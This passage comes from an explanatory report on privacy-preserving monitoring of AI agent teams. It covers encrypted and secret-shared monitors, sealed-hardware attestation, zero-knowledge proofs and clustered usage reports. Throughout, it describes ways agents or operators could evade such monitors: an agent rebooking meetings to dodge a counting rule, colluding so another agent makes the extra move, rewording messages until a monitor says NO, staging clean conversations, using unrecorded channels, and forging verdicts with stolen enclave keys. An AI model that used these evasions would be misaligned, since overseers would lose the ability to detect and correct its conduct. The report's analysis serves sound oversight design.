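An older approach uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute any function of encrypted data without decrypting it. *Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Banno, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a patient whose glucose sensor sends encrypted readings to a server. The server holds the rule as a finite automaton, which is a list of states and, for each state, the next state for every possible input.

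The server cannot see which state the automaton has reached, so it computes an answer for every state. For each one, it keeps an encrypted bit recording whether the remaining data would lead from there to a violation. When it processes another encrypted data bit, it updates each state's answer by choosing, under encryption, between the answers for the two states that could follow. This method must process the readings from last to first, so to monitor them as they arrive, Banno and colleagues either reverse the automaton in advance or process the readings in blocks. Reversal can greatly enlarge the automaton. According to figures compiled by Henzinger and colleagues, the reversed automaton for one glucose rule had 2.9 million states and took about 24 seconds per reading. The block version had 11,126 states and took 0.18 seconds, but it gives a verdict only at the end of each block.

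Only the patient can decrypt that verdict. This suits a patient who wants a warning and doesn't trust the server, but it is unsuitable for an overseer because a hospital under investigation could keep a bad verdict to itself. *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Waga, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to rules about measured signals, again with encrypted verdicts. Banno and colleagues' design protects the rule even from a client that breaks the protocol, though it still relies on the server to follow the protocol.

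In *Monitoring in the Dark* (Koll, Hang and colleagues, 2025), both the system (a drone, for example) and the monitor (such as a traffic authority) learn the result. They use a garbled circuit that takes the rule as an input, so one circuit works for any rule up to a certain complexity, but they have to fix the length of the trace in advance. For 200 time steps, the circuit had over two million wires. Checking simple rules on ten-step traces took about a second, but Koll and colleagues judged live monitoring impractical beyond about 50 steps. The length of an agent team's run is seldom known in advance, and Henzinger and colleagues' protocols can continue for as many rounds as necessary.

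Koll and colleagues' protocol also differs from the others in that it outputs a number instead of a bit. This number, the robustness, measures how far the trace stayed from breaking the rule. If blood sugar has to stay below 200 and peaks at 185, the robustness is 15. That is useful to engineers looking for near misses, but a monitor that knows its own threshold can subtract the robustness from it to get the patient's exact peak.

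A later protocol works with shared numbers instead of logic gates. In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026) checked traces of 250 readings in 0.13 to 1.59 seconds, depending on the type of rule and how they measured robustness. The parties first had to generate about 4.2 gigabytes of random data, which they can do long in advance. The protocol still needs the complete trace before it starts.

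Much of the computing time goes to work that an ordinary program would skip. If a rule concerns readings between ten and twenty minutes after an alarm, a normal monitor ignores the others. A monitor working on hidden data has to process every reading, because skipping some would reveal where the time window lies. For the same reason, it has to compute both branches of every "if" and discard one result.

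### Splitting the monitor among several computers

This cryptography is necessary because a single monitor receives everything the system sends. *Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the monitor among several computers. The system splits each observation into random-looking shares and sends one to each computer. The computers all know the rule, and they use their shares to calculate shares of the next state and the flag. They combine only their shares of the flag and keep the state in shares for the next round.

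Adding shared numbers is easy, but nearly every rule also needs multiplication, since an AND gate multiplies two bits. Karimi and colleagues used Shamir's scheme, as PC-SyncBB did. The scheme hides each secret in the constant term of a polynomial. For example, three computers can share the secrets 2 and 3 using the random lines $2 + 4z$ and $3 + z$. Each computer gets the values of both lines at $z$ equal to its own number. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime.

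| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Share of 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Product of the shares | 24 | 50 | 84 |

Two points determine a line, so any two computers could recover the 2 and the 3. The products lie on the curve $6 + 14z + 4z^2$. Its constant term is 6, the correct answer, but all three computers are needed to find it. If they multiplied again by another shared secret, they would need a fourth point, but three computers hold only three.

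To get back to a straight line, the computers use a triple prepared beforehand, which consists of two random numbers and their product, such as 7, 4 and 28. Nobody knows these numbers, but every computer holds a share of each. The computers announce the differences $2 - 7 = -5$ and $3 - 4 = -1$, which reveal nothing about the 2 and the 3 because the 7 and the 4 were random. Each computer then takes its share of 28, subtracts five times its share of 4, subtracts its share of 7 and adds 5. The results lie on a line and are shares of $28 - 20 - 7 + 5 = 6$. Every multiplication uses up a triple and requires an exchange of messages, though the computers can do independent multiplications at the same time.

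To check whether a counter exceeds 2, the computers need shares of its binary digits, so they must convert their shares of the whole number. Suppose the counter is 3 and they work modulo 8. They have already prepared shares of a random number, say 6, both as a whole number and as three bits. They add it to the counter and reveal the total, $3 + 6 = 9$, which is 1 modulo 8. Then they subtract the hidden bits of 6 from the public bits of 1, borrowing where necessary, to get shares of the bits of 3. Karimi and colleagues use such conversions to add numbers in the form that suits addition and compare them in the form that suits logic, without revealing the intermediate values.

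### One honest computer or a majority

In Karimi and colleagues' paper, the abstract and the privacy theorems require at least one honest computer, but the introduction requires an honest majority. In this model, all the computers follow the protocol, so an honest computer is one that does not pool its shares with others.

The number of computers that must keep their shares private depends on the kind of sharing. If recovering a secret takes every share, one such computer is enough to protect it. The experiments used three computers and lines like those above, so any two computers could have recovered everything by combining their shares. The published speeds therefore hold only when a majority of the computers, here two of the three, are honest.

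A protocol can require only one honest party, but preparing the triples then takes far more work. Koll and colleagues' 2026 protocol, for example, needs 4.2 gigabytes because it protects each of two parties from the other.

An overseer who owns all three computers can read the entire trace. The trace is protected only if the computers belong to organisations that are unlikely to combine their data, such as a regulator, a patients' association and a university. The hospital could run one of the three itself, but it would then learn the rule, and the other two could still pool their shares without its knowledge.

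That assumption makes monitoring quick. The table compares the time per round for three rules. The office rule requires that employees of one type in the building never outnumber those of another, and the lock rule forbids a program from locking or unlocking the same lock twice in a row.

| Rule | Banno and colleagues, in blocks | Henzinger and colleagues, hidden rule | Karimi and colleagues, three computers |
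|---|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | 0.05–0.18 s | 0.23–0.24 s | 0.08 s |
| Office access | 10 hours (estimate) | 18.9 s | 0.07–0.18 s |
| Locks | a million years (estimate) | 20.0 s | 0.16–1.27 s |

The two estimates come from Henzinger and colleagues. An automaton needs a separate state for each combination of values it might have to store, so the office rule would need over four billion states. A circuit can store the same counts in 32 bits. The ranges in the last column cover 10 to 1,000 doors and 100 to 1,000 locks. The lock rule takes longer to check because it is nearly all logic.

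These comparisons are rough because the groups used different machines and slightly different blood sugar rules. Karimi and colleagues claim an improvement of two to three orders of magnitude over garbled circuits, but their own figures show a factor of 14 to 250. That is still enough to go from checking assistants once a minute to checking every message.

### What a single bit leaves out

In round 5 of the example, the flag doesn't identify B, but the monitor can easily run a separate flag for each assistant. Separate flags still don't show why B did it. B's user may have gone into hospital that morning, or C may have asked B to keep moving the meeting, and the flags would be the same either way. An overseer who wants to know the reason has to ask for more of the record.

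B could also evade the rule by cancelling meeting BC and rebooking it in slot 3, which would leave the counter unchanged. An overseer who read the messages would notice this immediately, but one who received only zeros would have no reason to add a rule against it.

As with the encrypted search for a schedule, the monitor cannot tell whether the system's data are true. Garbled circuits add a further weakness, because in Henzinger and colleagues' protocols the system prepares the gates as well as the data. A dishonest system could send gates that always produce the label for 0, and the monitor would not notice, because all labels look random. They suggest future protocols that catch such cheating with some probability in each round. Even if that probability were only 10 per cent, a system that cheated in every round would have a 90 per cent chance of being caught within 22 rounds.

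Karimi and colleagues' design is better in this respect, because the system hands out shares and the monitor's computers do all the calculation. The system can lie about what happened but cannot fake the result. One of the monitor's computers could fake it, though, unless the shares carry authentication codes, which require extra time and communication.

Both groups also treat the system as a single party that holds the whole trace, which doesn't fit teams whose agents belong to different owners. Henzinger and colleagues list monitoring a distributed system as an open problem. The assistants in the example serve three users, none of whom should see all the events. With secret sharing, each assistant's wrapper could presumably send shares of its own records straight to the monitor's computers, but someone would have to work out how to order the records.

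### How much the flags can reveal

One bit per round may sound like nothing, but bits add up. Suppose monitoring lasts for at most $L$ rounds and stops at the first violation. There are then $L + 1$ possible outcomes: a violation in any one of the $L$ rounds, or none. An observer can learn at most

$$\log_2 (L + 1)$$

bits from them, or about 10 bits for 1,000 rounds. Separate flags for three assistants raise this to only 11.6 bits, if one assistant acts in each round, so naming the culprit costs little privacy.

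If monitoring continues after a violation, each round can add one bit, so the limit rises to $L$ bits. In Karimi and colleagues' description, the protocol ends at the first violation, but their sample code discards the offending step and continues. A real overseer would probably investigate each alarm and then restart monitoring. With at most three alarms in 1,000 rounds, the limit is about 27 bits.

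These figures are the most any rule could reveal. A sensible rule that the agents rarely break reveals far less. But ten bits is not negligible, because each assistant's valuations in the running example amount to only 4.75 bits.

### The case for a secret rule and the danger in it

People who know how they will be measured tend to work towards the measure. Henzinger and colleagues cite the English health service, which tied hospital funding to performance targets. At the Mid Staffordshire trust, pursuing financial targets led to the neglect of patients. Koll and colleagues expect drone operators to respond to traffic rules in the same way. Similarly, if B knows the limit is two moves a day, it could make two and ask C to make the third. Hiding the specification makes this harder to plan because B doesn't know the limit.

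The rule may not stay secret. If the overseer stops the team whenever the flag goes up, an agent can find the limit by trial and error, and B needs only one stop to learn that the third move is the problem. A secret rule also gives agents little guidance on how to behave, and someone accused of breaking it can hardly contest the accusation. So it works best alongside published rules, as a check on whether the agents follow the purpose of those rules or only their wording.

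The more serious danger comes from the monitor. If the trace includes A's valuations, the monitor can number A's 27 possible states and choose a rule that raises the flag in round 1 if A is in state 1, in round 2 if A is in state 2, and so on. After at most 26 rounds, the monitor can work out all of A's preferences from when the flag was raised, or from its absence. The monitor has followed the protocol, and the proof of security still holds, because a trusted third party who applied the same rule would have raised the same flags. The proof guarantees that the monitor learns only the result of its rule, but doesn't limit which rule it can choose.

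With robustness numbers, the monitor wouldn't even have to wait. It could set the rule that the first reading must be at least zero, and the robustness would equal that reading.

An open specification removes this danger because the system can inspect the rule and refuse to take part. If the rule has to stay secret, the system can limit the damage by leaving data out. The rule about moving meetings needs only who moved a meeting, who booked it and when the day changed. If the valuations are left out, no rule can read them, although the choice of fields also hints to the agents what the monitor is checking. Alternatively, the monitor could secretly pick one rule from a published list of, say, a hundred acceptable ones. An agent that wanted to be safe would have to obey them all. The monitor would then have to prove that its rule is on the list without revealing which one it is.

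### Rules about meaning

The examples so far involve only events that software can record in a fixed format, such as a move, a door or a reading. But many of the rules an overseer cares about concern what a message means, and AgentLeak showed that checking such rules takes a language model. A monitor could in principle run one on hidden data, since a language model is also a long series of additions, multiplications and comparisons.

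The difficulty is the length of the series. A model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, performs roughly a billion multiplications for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. The largest test by Karimi and colleagues, which tracked a car's position in 1,024 dimensions, used about 820,000 triples. A single token would need over a thousand times as many. In Koll and colleagues' 2026 protocol, preparing each triple takes about four kilobytes of communication, which comes to four terabytes per token. Garbled circuits would be worse. Even at a hundred gates per multiplication, the hidden protocol would take more than eight years per token at the speed of the office example.

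These estimates are rough and too high, because protocols designed for neural networks can prepare the multiplication of whole matrices at once, which greatly reduces the work. But agents write messages of hundreds of tokens, and the monitor would have to read every token. For now, checks on hidden data suit rules about countable events, while rules about meaning need a model that can read the text.

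One compromise is to let the wrapper run that model alongside the agent. The model would reduce each message to a few labels, such as "contains a diagnosis", and the wrapper would feed only the labels into the encrypted check. A circuit of a hundred gates could then apply a rule about diagnoses, but the overseer would have to trust that the wrapper had run the agreed model on the real messages.

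## Monitors sealed in hardware and proofs of compliance

Sealed hardware and mathematical proofs both reduce the overseer's need to trust whoever runs the monitoring model. A sealed monitor runs inside a protected part of a processor, where it reads everything unencrypted and releases only its verdict and a signed statement of which program produced it. Alternatively, the party that holds the messages can run the check itself and attach a proof that it did so correctly. Sealed hardware is already fast enough for language models, but proving a single answer from a mid-sized model takes minutes.

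### From locked memory to a signed verdict

A protected area of this kind is usually called an enclave or a trusted execution environment. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only to compute with it. The data should therefore stay private even if an attacker controls the operating system.

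Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to test a model's safety when the developer won't share the model and the auditor won't share the test questions. It works like this:

1. The enclave isolates the test program, so the machine's owner and its other software cannot read or change the program's memory.
2. The hardware measures the program by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
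3. The program generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key. This statement is the attestation.
4. The developer and the auditor check the signature against the hardware maker's published key, and the fingerprint against the code they agreed on. They then use the enclave's public key to send it the model and the questions in encrypted form.
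5. The program runs the test and releases a single score, with another attestation that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions.

Whoever requests an attestation usually supplies a random number that the hardware also signs, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.

To monitor agents, one can replace the test questions with messages and the score with a verdict. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this for a guardrail, a program that checks what an agent receives and sends. Their verification caught every attempt to alter the guardrail's code, the attestation or the agent's reply. However, the guardrail's language model ran outside the enclave, on another company's servers, so checking messages that contained medical records would expose them to that company.

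Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran models of 7 to 9 billion parameters inside sealed hardware, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip (GPU) in confidential mode, with another model of similar size as the monitor. The monitor's signed verdict includes a fingerprint of the attestation for the answer it checked. That attestation refers to the attestations for the model and its input.

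### A hospital and an insurer

Suppose a hospital's agent asks an insurer's agent to approve a knee operation. The hospital's agent may disclose the scan, the treatments already tried and the price. It must not mention that the patient takes medication for depression, and the insurer's agent must not ask about it. A regulator wants to know whether the agents keep to these limits, but has no right to read the patient's record.

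*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar arrangement for a regulator who checks how a business stores personal data. The parties agree in advance on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. In the knee case, the model is prompted to check whether the hospital's agent disclosed health information that the request did not need, and whether the insurer's agent asked for any. It can answer only YES or NO.

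The wrapper around each agent encrypts a copy of every message for the enclave. When the negotiation ends, the monitor reads the whole conversation. The enclave then releases only:

- a YES or NO for each agent;
- the case number;
- a fingerprint of the conversation;
- a fingerprint of the monitor, including its model and prompt;
- the regulator's random number;
- the hardware's signature on all of the above.

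No quotation, explanation or message number leaves the enclave, which erases the conversation. The two answers reveal at most two bits about the conversation. The fingerprint could reveal more, because someone who suspected what a standard form said could hash that guess and compare it with the fingerprint. To prevent this, the wrappers add a long random number to the conversation before the enclave hashes it. Timing can also leak information, since a model takes longer to write a longer answer. Duddu and He therefore make their main model generate a fixed number of tokens every time.

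A written explanation would be more useful to the regulator than a YES, but it might repeat the diagnosis. Duddu and He tested this risk by having three models answer questions about documents that contained protected names, places and dates. When the questions were designed to extract these items, the unprotected models revealed them in 59 to 100 per cent of cases. With extra training and a monitor that had suspicious answers rewritten, the rate fell to 1 to 3 per cent. These results are probably too favourable. An automatic tool chose the protected items, so leaks of anything it missed didn't count. The judge that looked for paraphrased leaks was the same model as the monitor, Qwen3-8B, so it probably missed the same kinds of leak.

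The agents could also run inside the enclave, as *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposed for inventors and investors. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a version in which the program releases the contract if the agents reach a deal, and otherwise releases nothing and deletes the negotiation. This would protect a patient whose claim the insurer refused, but it would destroy the evidence behind a YES.

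### When the right program gives the wrong answer

The attestation shows the regulator that the agreed model ran on the conversation, but not that it classified the conversation correctly. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the guardrail model Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of safe ones. They warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as if it were proof of safety.

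If a monitor with these error rates reads 1,000 negotiations, 10 of which contain an improper disclosure, it catches about 5 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 109 other conversations. The regulator receives about 114 identical alarms and cannot tell which are real. If agents leak as often as they did in AgentLeak, false alarms matter less, but the monitor misses over 300 leaks. Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. The regulator would still need access to the conversation to check whether an alarm was false, and a NO would give it no reason to ask for access.

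The regulator can estimate the monitor's error rates by giving it invented negotiations with known answers. With Schnabl and colleagues' method, the regulator could keep these test cases secret so that nobody could tune the monitor to them. But invented negotiations may be easier to judge than real ones.

The hospital and the insurer also had to inspect the monitor before they approved it, so each can run a copy. A dishonest party could reword a message until its copy returned NO. Keeping the monitor secret would make this harder, but then the parties could not check what they were agreeing to.

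### What sealing costs

Early prototypes were slow because they had no GPU inside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. (The factor of 21.7 in their introduction compares an ordinary processor with a GPU, without the enclave.) Jin and colleagues' agent took 25 to 38 per cent longer to respond, and its server cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

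GPUs with a confidential mode have removed most of this overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) still found a steady loss of throughput, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports nearly normal speed on Nvidia's newer chips after changes to software and settings. In Duddu and He's system, the monitor took 8.6 seconds to check an answer, and measuring and signing added only about 0.1 per cent to the running time. By comparison, they cite about five minutes per token for running a 7-billion-parameter model under secure multiparty computation.

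Sealed hardware can also run large commercial models. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings. According to Google, the phone connects through another company's relay, which hides its network address, and verifies the server before sending any data. Servers with AMD enclaves handle the request and pass it to Google's own AI chips, which Google says it has hardened to give similar protection. Google also says that the system discards the data when the session ends and that administrators cannot access it, even in an emergency.

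Google publishes fingerprints of the server programs, and an outside auditor reviewed the design. But at launch, Google checked its servers' attestations against its own internal list and planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence later. An overseer using such a service for monitoring would want outside inspection from the start, and would have to accept that no investigator could recover what the monitor had read.

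### Trusting the chip maker and the reviewers

An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware's signing key. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers had extracted such keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines and shown that stolen keys could defeat the confidential mode of Nvidia's GPUs. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack is cheap but requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD responded with advisories, but according to SC Media, neither company intended to issue mitigations.

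It therefore matters who keeps the machine. If the hospital hosts the monitor, it has physical access and a motive to cheat. With a stolen key, it could sign a NO for a conversation that no monitor had read. Renting the machine from a cloud company would shift that access from the hospital to the company's staff. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check on hardware from several makers. A forger would then have to break every system. But each system would hold the private data, so breaking any one of them could expose it.

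The regulator also depends on whoever approved the code. A fingerprint is useful only if someone has reviewed the program it identifies, and every update produces a new fingerprint that requires another review. If a reviewer misses a fault in the output filter, the hardware will still attest to a program that leaks private data.

### Proving a statement about a hidden number

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it needs no special hardware. Garbled circuits and secret-shared monitors also hide data, but a proof is a file that one party can create alone and anyone can check later.

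Take the earlier rule that a scheduling assistant may move other assistants' meetings at most twice a day. Suppose B has made one such move. B's wrapper picks a secret random number, 5, and publishes

$$C = 2^1 \times 3^5 \equiv 3 \pmod{23}.$$

This is a commitment to the count of 1. It doesn't reveal the count, because three moves and the random number 2 would give the same result: $2^3 \times 3^2 = 72 \equiv 3$. With numbers this small, B could later claim that the count was 3. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find a second pair that gives the same result.

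The overseer can now calculate a commitment to the number of moves B has left. It divides $2^2$ by $C$ and gets 9, since $9 \times 3 = 27 \equiv 4$. To show that it obeyed the rule, B proves that the count and the number of moves left each fit in two binary digits. If B had made three moves, it would have −1 left. The exponents in this example wrap round at 11, so −1 becomes 10, which needs four binary digits.

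For the proof, B commits to each digit separately and shows that it is 0 or 1 without revealing which. It does this by answering a mathematical challenge computed by hashing the commitments together with the details of the request. B therefore cannot prepare for the challenge or reuse a proof from an earlier request.

Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a working system of this kind. A proof about a 32-bit number was 608 bytes long and took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to check. In the main example, a trading agent proves that a client's order is under a $10 million limit without revealing that it is for $7.35 million. Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, use proofs to let an auditor check the format, type and token count of agents' messages, and report a communication overhead of under 4.14 per cent. Neither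 system can show whether a message contains a diagnosis.

### Proving what a language model concluded

To answer that question without an enclave, the hospital could run the agreed model on its own copy of the conversation and prove that the model answered NO. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, shows how such a proof can work one layer of the model at a time:

1. The prover publishes a commitment to the model's weights, so it cannot switch to a different model later.
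2. It runs the model and commits to the input and to the output of every layer.
3. For each layer, it proves that the committed output follows from the committed input and the weights.
4. The verifier checks every proof, and checks that each layer's output is the next layer's input.

The widest complete layers Wang measured had 128 numbers per token and took 94 seconds each to prove. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has twelve layers with a width of 768. Wang projects that proving one run of the model would take about 14 minutes on a GPU.

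Other systems are faster. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) report their own measurements. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives results for an earlier system, zkLLM, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a figure for another, zkPyTorch.

| Source | Model | Input | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 s |
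| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | one full run | 388 s |
| *Toward Web 4.0* | Llama-3 8B | one token | 150 s |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 131 s |

The comparison is loose, because the hardware differs and the last figure covers only the operations the system proves. Still, 512 tokens is enough for a short exchange between two agents, and a model can read it and give a one-word verdict in a single pass. If the monitor writes out its reasoning first, as Duddu and He's monitor does, the hospital's proof has to cover that text too. Proofs that take minutes could support a daily report to the regulator, but they are too slow to stop a message before the other agent receives it.

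*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a much faster method. The prover commits to all the model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the values along a path through the network, which the verifier can check in about 12 milliseconds. But the revealed values come from the private conversation and may expose some of it.

Proving that a model ran correctly does not improve its judgment. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out that the proof will still pass if a correctly run model gives a false answer.

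### Messages missing from the record

Sealed monitors and proofs depend on the accuracy of the record they receive. B's wrapper could commit to a false count and the proof would still be valid, as with the committed valuations earlier.

The calendar server could prevent this by signing the commitment. Gopalakrishna also combines proofs with enclaves. The attestation contains a fingerprint of the commitment, and the proof depends on the attestation, so the overseer can tell which program read the value. Gopalakrishna has tested this only with simulated attestations. The source would also have to encrypt its data directly for the enclave, or the machine's owner could substitute false data before it reaches the enclave.

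Omissions are harder to detect than false values. Each log entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain, but this doesn't help if a message was never logged. In the knee case, the hospital and the insurer each keep a record. If the hospital submits 14 messages and the insurer 15, the enclave can report a mismatch without revealing what the extra message said. It would find no mismatch if both sides left the message out, or if the agents had talked on a channel that neither wrapper recorded, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

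*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, found no benchmark that tests the complete chain of evidence. In the work it reviewed, it also found no established guarantee against tampering.

An organisation can make unrecorded channels less useful by refusing to act on anything that lacks a valid proof, as Gopalakrishna recommends. The insurer's payment system, for example, could reject any claim without a signed verdict on the negotiation. The agents could still reach an agreement elsewhere and then stage a clean conversation for the monitor. The regulator might notice this only by looking across many cases and seeing that the insurer kept approving expensive operations after very short discussions.

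## Reports on groups of conversations in place of transcripts

Somebody has to compare thousands of negotiations to notice that an insurer keeps approving expensive operations after very short discussions. Reading them all would expose every patient's data, and few overseers would have the time. An overseer can instead have a language model read the conversations, sort them into groups and describe each group in a sentence or two. The overseer sees only the descriptions and group sizes. Unlike a flag or a proof, this kind of report doesn't need a rule written in advance.

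In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe a well-documented system of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built Clio to study how people use them and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

### From a conversation to a line in a report

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations and processes them in six steps:

1. A small model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. It keeps each answer to two sentences at most and leaves out names and other identifying details. Ordinary code records simpler features, such as the number of turns.
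2. A program converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard algorithm then groups similar lists into clusters.
3. Clio drops any cluster that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads 50 random answers from each cluster and 50 from just outside it. It writes a short name and a two-sentence description that set the cluster apart from its neighbours.
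5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.
6. A model sorts the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down to thousands of clusters.

Only the model in the first step reads the raw conversations. An ordinary analyst sees only the final names, descriptions and totals, though a few authorised staff can open the conversations behind a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $49.

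The report can include only what the model says in answer to the question in the first step. Suppose Clio processed the case of the hospital scheduling agent that sent a complete medical record to a second agent. Asked what the task was, the model might answer, "The agent booked an appointment and had another agent verify it." That answer would be accurate and protect the patient's privacy, but it would omit the leak. A question about whether the agent shared unnecessary health information might reveal the leak, but someone would have to think to ask it.

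To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio put 94 per cent of them under the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, it got 84 per cent right. The researchers think that Claude's tendency to avoid these topics lowered the quality of both the test conversations and the summaries. An overseer looks mainly for harmful conversations, so 84 per cent is the more relevant figure.

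People also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations and found 96 per cent of them accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests. Agents' runs are often long and varied, so Clio may summarise them less accurately.

### A spam network that no single conversation showed

Clio once identified a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but when staff investigated the accounts, they found a coordinated network using automated accounts to produce spam, and they banned it. They found another network because many accounts had used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play.

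Clio found these networks with the usual privacy protections off. For safety work, Anthropic does not apply the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and authorised staff can link the results to accounts. The case is therefore good evidence that grouping conversations can reveal coordinated misuse, but weaker evidence that an outside overseer would have caught it. The spam cluster was large enough that a privacy-protected report might have included it, but the overseer would have seen only that many people wanted help with keywords and could not have investigated the accounts.

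Clusters can also show where another monitor makes mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the researchers found that the classifiers wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In the knee-operation example, a regulator could use the same comparison to learn which kinds of negotiation set off false alarms, without reading the negotiations.

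### Business customers and single tool calls

The results published in 2024 covered only people with free or Pro accounts. They excluded business customers, including everyone who used the API, which lets a company's own software call Claude. Many companies run their agents through the API, so the published results contained little information about agents. Anthropic used Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but kept those results internal.

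Anthropic has since widened the coverage. In September 2025, it included API customers for the first time in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It found that 77 per cent of business uses followed a pattern of automation, compared with about half of uses on Claude.ai. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) was sampling conversations every day from its chat service, its agent products and the API traffic customers send it directly. It said that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people were using AI, because more and more sessions were long tasks carried out by agents.

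With agents, it is not obvious what should count as one conversation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 individual tool calls from the API because the researchers could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same run. Claude estimated that 80 per cent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible.

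One of the clusters consisted of calls that retrieved and displayed patients' medical records. A hospital's agent may be supposed to make such calls. The scheduling agent's mistake was to pass the record on afterwards, and a study of single calls cannot connect that to the retrieval. The researchers also could not tell whether some of the riskiest actions were real or part of a test. They could follow sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from start to finish, but people use it overwhelmingly for software work.

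### Outside researchers behind Anthropic's filter

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a 2026 pilot that let three outside groups design their own studies of Anthropic's usage data. The groups were a Stanford lab that studies how people work with language technologies, an Oxford lab that studies how people process information, and METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face hack. Each group got results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. The Stanford and Oxford labs studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code. The pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it did not cover most of the agents that businesses build for themselves.

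The partners wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. These could be open-ended ("what task is the user working on?"), multiple-choice or numerical, such as how often Claude corrected itself. The partners first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, where they could compare Claude's answers with the transcripts. Anthropic then ran the final questions on its own servers. The partners received cluster descriptions, tallies and the number of conversations in each category, but no transcripts.

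The Stanford lab found that in over half the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. METR had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI and compared this with the time it actually took. According to Anthropic (2026), early results suggest that newer models save users more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers. In early December 2026, Anthropic still listed METR's and Oxford's write-ups as unfinished.

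Before sharing the results, Anthropic's staff read the description of every cluster. They altered or removed 1.9 per cent of the clusters for Stanford, 3.3 per cent for Oxford and 1.8 per cent for METR. They also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected its wording had produced misleading clusters. The contracts allowed Anthropic to object only on grounds of user privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, or information that could help people break its rules. Otherwise, the partners could publish even findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic.

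Anthropic shared most of the clusters that described misuse, but withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. That is sensible for data meant for publication, but a safety overseer might need those clusters more than any others. Anthropic also chose the sample and ran the model. Relying on Anthropic for both does little harm in a study of productivity, but it would be a serious weakness if METR were checking whether Anthropic's own agents had broken the rules. A sealed monitor could prove that the agreed program had processed the data, but not that the sample was random or that the staff had removed clusters only for the stated reasons.

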